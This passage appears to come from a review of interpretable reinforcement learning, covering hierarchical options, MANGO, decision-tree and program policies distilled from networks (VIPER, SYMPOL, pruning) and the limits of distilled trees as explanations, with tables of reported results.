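An agent can also lose reward if it must finish each option before choosing another, because something unexpected may happen partway through that makes a different option better. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates this loss into a part that comes from *acting* under this restriction and a part that comes from *training* for it. "Semi-Markov" refers to decisions that last for varying numbers of steps.

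They illustrate both with a small grid in which every step costs 1. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal.

| The higher level trained to | Acting: finish each subtask | Acting: choose again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| finish each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

Changing only how the trained agent acts saves 1 step, and also training it for the new schedule saves 3 more. Changing only the training makes performance worse, because the agent relies on chances to switch that it never gets.

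Liu and Jing propose a remedy for each loss. In the simpler one, the agent trains as usual, then chooses a subtask again at every step after training. The other also changes what the agent learns. It still finishes each subtask while collecting experience, but it learns values for an agent that can switch at any time. They tested both remedies in a four-room grid. In one version, some moves slip to a neighbouring square, and in another, some teleport the agent to a random square. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when a third of moves slip or teleport.

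| Grid | Finishes each option | Can switch, trained as usual | Can switch, trained to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleports, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleports, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Most of the gain came from the change in training, as it did in the small grid. Some of the averages come from trained agents that differ widely. The average of 41.8, for instance, has a standard deviation of 35.1 across ten policies, so a few bad policies may account for much of that average.

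The gains were less consistent in simulated robots. Switching freely after ordinary training raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% on one task, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points on three others. In a running task, a second stage of training with free switching improved returns by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight. Both gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

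Liu and Jing also prove that, with two levels, choosing again at every step is never worse, provided that the higher-level policy is the best one for its original schedule. In deeper hierarchies it can do harm, because lower tasks may have different rewards from the tasks above them. Choosing again also wouldn't help the agent in the room with two doors. If "leave the room" is its only option, the agent will choose it at every step and still go through the near door.

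Letting an agent switch options at any time probably makes it somewhat harder to interpret. An observer can still see the name of the active option, but can no longer expect the agent to follow it until its stopping condition is met. NEXUS already works this way, since it chooses a skill again at every step.

### A design that aims at both readability and efficiency

Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent that learns quickly when rewards are rare and makes decisions people can follow. In *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, they tested MANGO on a 16 × 16 grid where the agent has to reach a gift without falling into a hole.

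The designers define the layers by hand. Each layer groups the squares into larger blocks, first 2 × 2, then 4 × 4, then 8 × 8. An option moves the agent one block up, down, left or right by calling options from the layer below, and it stops when the agent enters a different block. An observer could therefore see both that the agent is heading for the right-hand side of the map and which smaller moves it is using to get there. The designers train the bottom layer first and freeze each layer before training the next.

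MANGO reached a high success rate sooner than ordinary Q-learning but took longer to level off. With careful tuning, many runs ended with near-perfect success, but slightly wrong settings often led to partial or complete failure. This happened because a bottom layer that hadn't learned to avoid holes caused errors in every layer above it.

The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Arcudi and colleagues also argue that the layers make decisions transparent, but they didn't test whether anyone understood or predicted the agent better. Experience with reward bars suggests that such a test could easily show little benefit.

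MANGO could also have the two-door problem. An option earns its reward for entering the right block, wherever it crosses the boundary, so discounting favours the nearest crossing even if that makes the rest of the route longer. However, each layer has a "task action" that hands control to a finer layer trained on the real reward, and this might avoid the detour.

### Where a hierarchy improves learning

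According to Klissarov and colleagues, hierarchical agents usually lose some final performance but learn from less data. An agent that commits to an option explores further than one that changes direction at random, and it has fewer decisions to consider when working out what led to a reward. If a non-hierarchical agent would never find a good policy in the time available, a hierarchical one can be both easier to interpret and better at the task.

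Liu and Jing's experiments support the point about exploration. Agents that could switch options at every step from the start of training learned less well than agents that finished each option before choosing another. In their four-room grids, the best results mostly came from finishing options during training and switching freely afterwards, so designers can keep much of the benefit of finishing options without all of its drawbacks.

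The advantage depends on having a suitable hierarchy. Discovering one can take more data and computation than solving the task directly, and one that doesn't suit the task slows learning. A hierarchy helps mainly when the agent can reuse its options on many tasks, or when the options come from existing knowledge. Options that a person supplies are the easiest to interpret because they come with names.

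## Policies written as programs and decision trees

The named skills in a hierarchical agent are usually still neural networks. Some researchers replace the network that picks the actions with something a person can read line by line, usually a *decision tree*. This is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In Pong, the first test might be "is the ball above the paddle?", with "move up" on one branch and a further test on the other. The points where a tree branches or ends are its *nodes*, and the end nodes, which hold the actions, are its *leaves*. A tree can also be written as a small computer program made of nested if-else statements.

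Researchers can produce a tree or program policy in two ways. In *distillation*, they train a network as usual and then train a tree or program to imitate it. Alternatively, they can train the tree or program directly from reward. Saulières lists 17 papers that extract trees from trained policies and 10 that learn trees directly. For programs, the counts are 5 and 3. Distillation is popular partly because trees are hard to train by gradient descent. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes none of the actions, so there is no gradient to follow.

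### How distillation works

The simplest method is to record the network playing and fit a tree that predicts its actions. The trouble starts when the tree makes a mistake and reaches a state that never came up in the recordings, because it has no example of what to do there. An algorithm called DAgger deals with this by letting the tree make its mistakes during training:

1. The network plays, and the researchers record each state along with the network's action.
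2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these pairs, adding one test at a time so that each test separates the actions as cleanly as possible.
3. The tree plays. The researchers record the states it reaches and look up what the network would have done in each.
4. They add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new tree to all of them, and go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, they typically keep the best of the trees.

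Some mistakes cost more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore gave each state a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a)

which is the network's estimate of how much the worst action would lose. In the corridor from the first section, the weights are 0.081 in A, 0.171 in B and 0.19 in C, so a copying error in C counts more than twice as much as one in A. Their method, VIPER, picks training examples in proportion to these weights. It produced trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's, though *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees still don't make the best trade-off between size and performance.

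VIPER's trees had up to 1,000 nodes, too many for a person to read. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove properties of the trees instead. In a toy version of Pong with a single paddle, the ball's motion and the tree's choices both follow simple linear formulas, so a standard solver can check every starting position in a given range at once. The solver found a case where the tree lost, but after the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never lost.

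### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for a substitute they could apply to thousands of policies. They started from the idea that a policy is readable if a person could work through it by hand.

The researchers distilled networks for 16 environments: eight small control tasks (such as balancing a pole on a cart), four simulated robots from the MuJoCo collection, and four Atari games. For the Atari games, the policies received a list of object positions instead of the screen. The researchers tried 15 kinds of policy: a linear formula, ordinary trees in five sizes from 4 to 128 nodes, *oblique* trees (where a test can combine several features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's) in the same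 sizes, and four small networks. They produced about 40,000 policies in total.

The researchers measured how long each policy took to compute one action and how many bytes it took up. A large tree can take up more bytes than a small network but compute an action faster, because each decision follows a single path through the tree, while the network has to do all of its arithmetic every time. Before measuring, the researchers rewrote every policy as plain Python with one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same result regardless of size.

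Trees scored as more readable than networks when readability was measured by computing time, which agrees with earlier studies of human readers. Some networks scored as more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when the measure was size. Neither measure depends on what the inputs mean, so a test on "feature 13" scores the same as a test on the ball's height.

The trade-off between reward and readability differed by task. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, whose state has 20 numbers, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17, but no policy solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how quickly a good policy could be computed, with 81% of the total importance in a model that also included features such as episode length. The best compromise was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong, where the least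 readable policies failed.

### Where a tree matches the network

"Solved" is a lower bar than "as good as the network". Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and compared their scores directly. These are seven of them:

| Task | Network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
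| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer (robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The HalfCheetah tree scored well above the 3,000 points needed to count as solving the task in the 2025 evaluation, but 44% lower than the network. In LunarLander, the tree scored higher than the network it had learned from. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network was overfitted and that simplifying it helped.

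Much smaller trees can sometimes match the networks they imitate. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled networks into oblique trees of up to 64 nodes and turned the trees into Python programs. These programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, a one-legged robot. The paper also reports a match on HalfCheetah, which is hard to reconcile with the result above, since Ringer and Tokic based their trees on the same method. On the Atari games, trees that tested only one feature at a time never came close to the networks. An oblique tree can check whether the ball is above the paddle with a single comparison, but an ordinary tree has to approximate that check with a series of separate tests on the two heights.

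No 64-node tree matched the network in Tennis either. The researchers got a better result by distilling two 32-node trees, one for each side of the net, and adding a line of code to switch between them.

The smallest example comes from civil engineering. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy for maintaining a bridge and pruned it to one test and two leaves. The pruned tree performed about as well as a neural network.

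### Pruning a tree and checking each cut

Ringer and Tokic then shrank their trees while monitoring the effect on reward. Their best method counts the visits to each node during play, removes a batch of the least visited nodes, and runs the smaller tree in the environment. If the reward falls below a limit, the method rejects the cut, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. This protects rarely used but important nodes, such as one that handles an emergency.

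The limit allows small losses. Suppose the original tree scores 100, and the researchers let each cut lower the score by up to 5 but set a floor of 80. If the first cut leaves a score of 96, the next may lower it to 91, and later cuts may lower it further until it reaches 80. The test also compares plain averages, so luck can affect which cuts pass.

The results for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine control show both problems. The network scored about 262.

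| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves, 3% of the original number, did better than the one with 116 and passed 200, the usual threshold for solving the task. Because the rewards vary so much, it's hard to tell how much of the recovery came from removing harmful branches. In CartPole, the method reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of performance.

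### Searching for a program directly

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learn programs without copying a neural network. The programs schedule jobs on factory machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Each program chooses between five rules that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". It bases the choice on five measures that people defined in advance, such as the share of machines that are free. The search makes random changes to the program's structure, tunes the numbers in each new version, and keeps the best one.

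Hu and colleagues limit programs to a depth of 4 because people find large programs hard to understand. They took this limit from earlier work on learned programs, not from a test with readers. It may reduce performance, since they also prove that, under certain assumptions, the bound on a program's performance shortfall shrinks exponentially as depth grows. Programs within the limit can still be hard to read, because four full levels of if-else statements contain 15 conditions, and each condition is a weighted sum with six numbers.

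On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the program's schedules were 1.02% longer than the best known ones. The excess was 7.06% for a PPO network that chose between the same five rules and 3.90% for a conventional solver given an hour. On the smallest problems in the same collection, it was 9.14% for the program, 16.96% for the network and 0.02% for the solver. Some networks that build schedules without these rules also beat the program on most of the smaller problems.

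The comparison with PPO probably depends more on the training method than on whether the policy is a program. The reward arrives only when the schedule is complete, so it is hard for a critic to estimate the value of earlier steps, whereas the program search uses only the final result.

### Training a tree with ordinary reinforcement learning

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training a decision tree policy with PPO. The tree uses strict yes-or-no tests when the agent acts, but SYMPOL treats each test as a gradual transition when it calculates an update, which gives a usable gradient. The critic is still a neural network, but the agent doesn't need it after training, so nobody has to read it.

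The finished trees had 50.5 nodes on average. The distilled trees in the table had up to eight levels and averaged 291.6.

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Training the tree directly helped a lot in Pendulum, but neither kind of tree learned to land the rocket in LunarLander. Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree could land it in the continuous version of the task, so a small tree that lands well probably exists for this version too, but training didn't find it.

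### The tree that had learned the wrong task

Marton and colleagues also trained a tree in DistShift, a small gridworld where the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal in the top-right corner. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training. The tree solved the task consistently, with an average reward of 0.939, compared with 0.951 for a neural network.

The researchers then read the tree. Its rules kept an empty square to the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. It had no rule for finding the goal or for getting around lava that blocked the way, so they predicted that the agent would fail if the layout changed. When they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. Networks failed in the same way, but to discover this in a network, someone would have had to think of the test first. After training with random layouts,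 the new tree had rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and it solved the changed levels.

The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck isn't pursuing any goal competently, so this is closer to an ordinary failure to generalise. The result is still useful, because reading the policy showed what it was missing before anyone had seen it fail.

### Why a distilled copy guarantees less

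SYMPOL's tree is the policy itself, so its rules determine what the agent does. A distilled tree is only a copy of a network's policy. If developers discard the network and run the tree, they can read exactly what they are running, and the only risk is a loss of performance, which can be large. Across Marton and colleagues' tasks, the drop in reward from network to distilled tree averaged 2.5 standard deviations for trees with eight levels and 3.4 for trees with five.

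The problem is worse when developers keep running the network and use the tree to explain it. The tree imitates the network only in the states that came up during distillation. In the corridor, a tree that always steps right would look like a perfect copy of a network that heads for G. Developers who read such a tree could find a fault that the network doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

A farming example from Kohler and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how this can happen, because the original rule was known. A human expert's policy gave maize three doses of fertiliser, 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The distilled program always chose the same action as the expert, but it distinguished the second dose from the third by testing whether nitrogen minus the crop's biomass was below −930.64. Biomass grows over the season, so it can stand in for the date. In a year when the crop grew slowly,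 the program and the expert might well choose different actions.

A high rate of agreement with the original network also does not guarantee a high reward. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a LunarLander network into a tree that chose the same action in 78.0% of states and a set of linear formulas that did so in 73.0%. The tree earned 45.6% of the network's reward, and the formulas earned 198.4%. Bastani and colleagues had shown why in 2018 with an artificial environment in which a policy that almost always agrees with the expert earns nothing because it makes a mistake at the one critical moment.

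A distilled copy can still help find a real fault in the original agent, if the original is then tested. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distilled a Pong agent into a tree and noticed that the tree relied on the opponent's paddle. The opponent constantly follows the ball, so its position is nearly as useful as the ball's. When the researchers hid the opponent, ordinary deep networks trained on Pong failed to catch the ball, although saliency maps had suggested that their decisions had a sensible basis.

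### Does readability cost performance?

Kohler and colleagues conclude from the 2025 evaluation that making a policy more interpretable doesn't necessarily make it worse and can even improve it. This is well supported for particular tasks, since small trees do as well as networks in CartPole, MountainCar and several Atari games. But in the same evaluation, distilled policies performed worse than the networks on average in both the robot tasks and Atari, even with the best imitation method. The loss in performance seems to be small when a few inputs are enough to decide what to do, and large when the agent has to coordinate many joints or keep track of many objects.

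Some researchers have gone further and argued that programs cope better than networks with new situations. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reran some of the experiments behind this claim. In one, a network had driven a simulated racing car around its training track in 54 seconds, compared with 61 for a program, but crashed on new tracks where the program finished. Rajabpour and colleagues trained networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. These took 77 seconds on the training track, and 76% and 69% of them completed the two new ones. (Only 13 of the 30 networks learned the training track at all, and the percentages refer to those 13.)

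On five gridworld tasks, a network received the same sparse inputs as the programs, plus its own last action. It transferred from small grids to 100 × 100 ones without losing performance on four of the tasks, while the programs got perfect scores on two. Much of the programs' apparent advantage came from driving cautiously and using a short list of relevant inputs, which a network can also do.

### Rules without reasons

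A tree shows what an agent does in each case, but the reason may remain unclear. One of Hu and colleagues' programs switches to the rule "most work remaining first" when

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where AM is the share of machines available and the other letters stand for similar measures. Anyone can calculate the answer, and see that free machines count against the rule. Why they should count by 0.84, or at all, is a question about which schedules turned out well in training, and the program contains no record of that.

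Readers also need to know what the inputs mean. Qian and colleagues' trees for Ms. Pac-Man test 16 numbers produced by a neural network. One path runs "feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, feature 11 is at most 20.08, so take action 7". The form is perfectly readable, but nobody knows what feature 13 represents. (The trees in the paper's diagrams also stop at three levels, while the reported scores belong to the full trees.)

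When a policy's inputs have names, people can edit the policy as well as read it. One of the six tests in Kohler and colleagues' Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle. They replaced it with the ball's height, and the program kept playing well without retraining when the opponent stopped following the ball. In Seaquest, the researchers knew from the game's manual that players should rescue divers, although the game gives no reward for collecting each one. They added one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver, which raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

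Someone has to choose the names, though, and that choice limits what the agent can learn. If the list of objects in Seaquest leaves out the oxygen bar, no tree can learn to surface when oxygen runs low. Programs that extract objects from Ms. Pac-Man's screen can treat the walls as background, although an agent needs them to find its way through the maze. Delfosse and colleagues' agents also depend on a list of relations, such as distance and speed, that people wrote in advance. A cue that nobody named can't appear in the tree, even if the original network relied on it.
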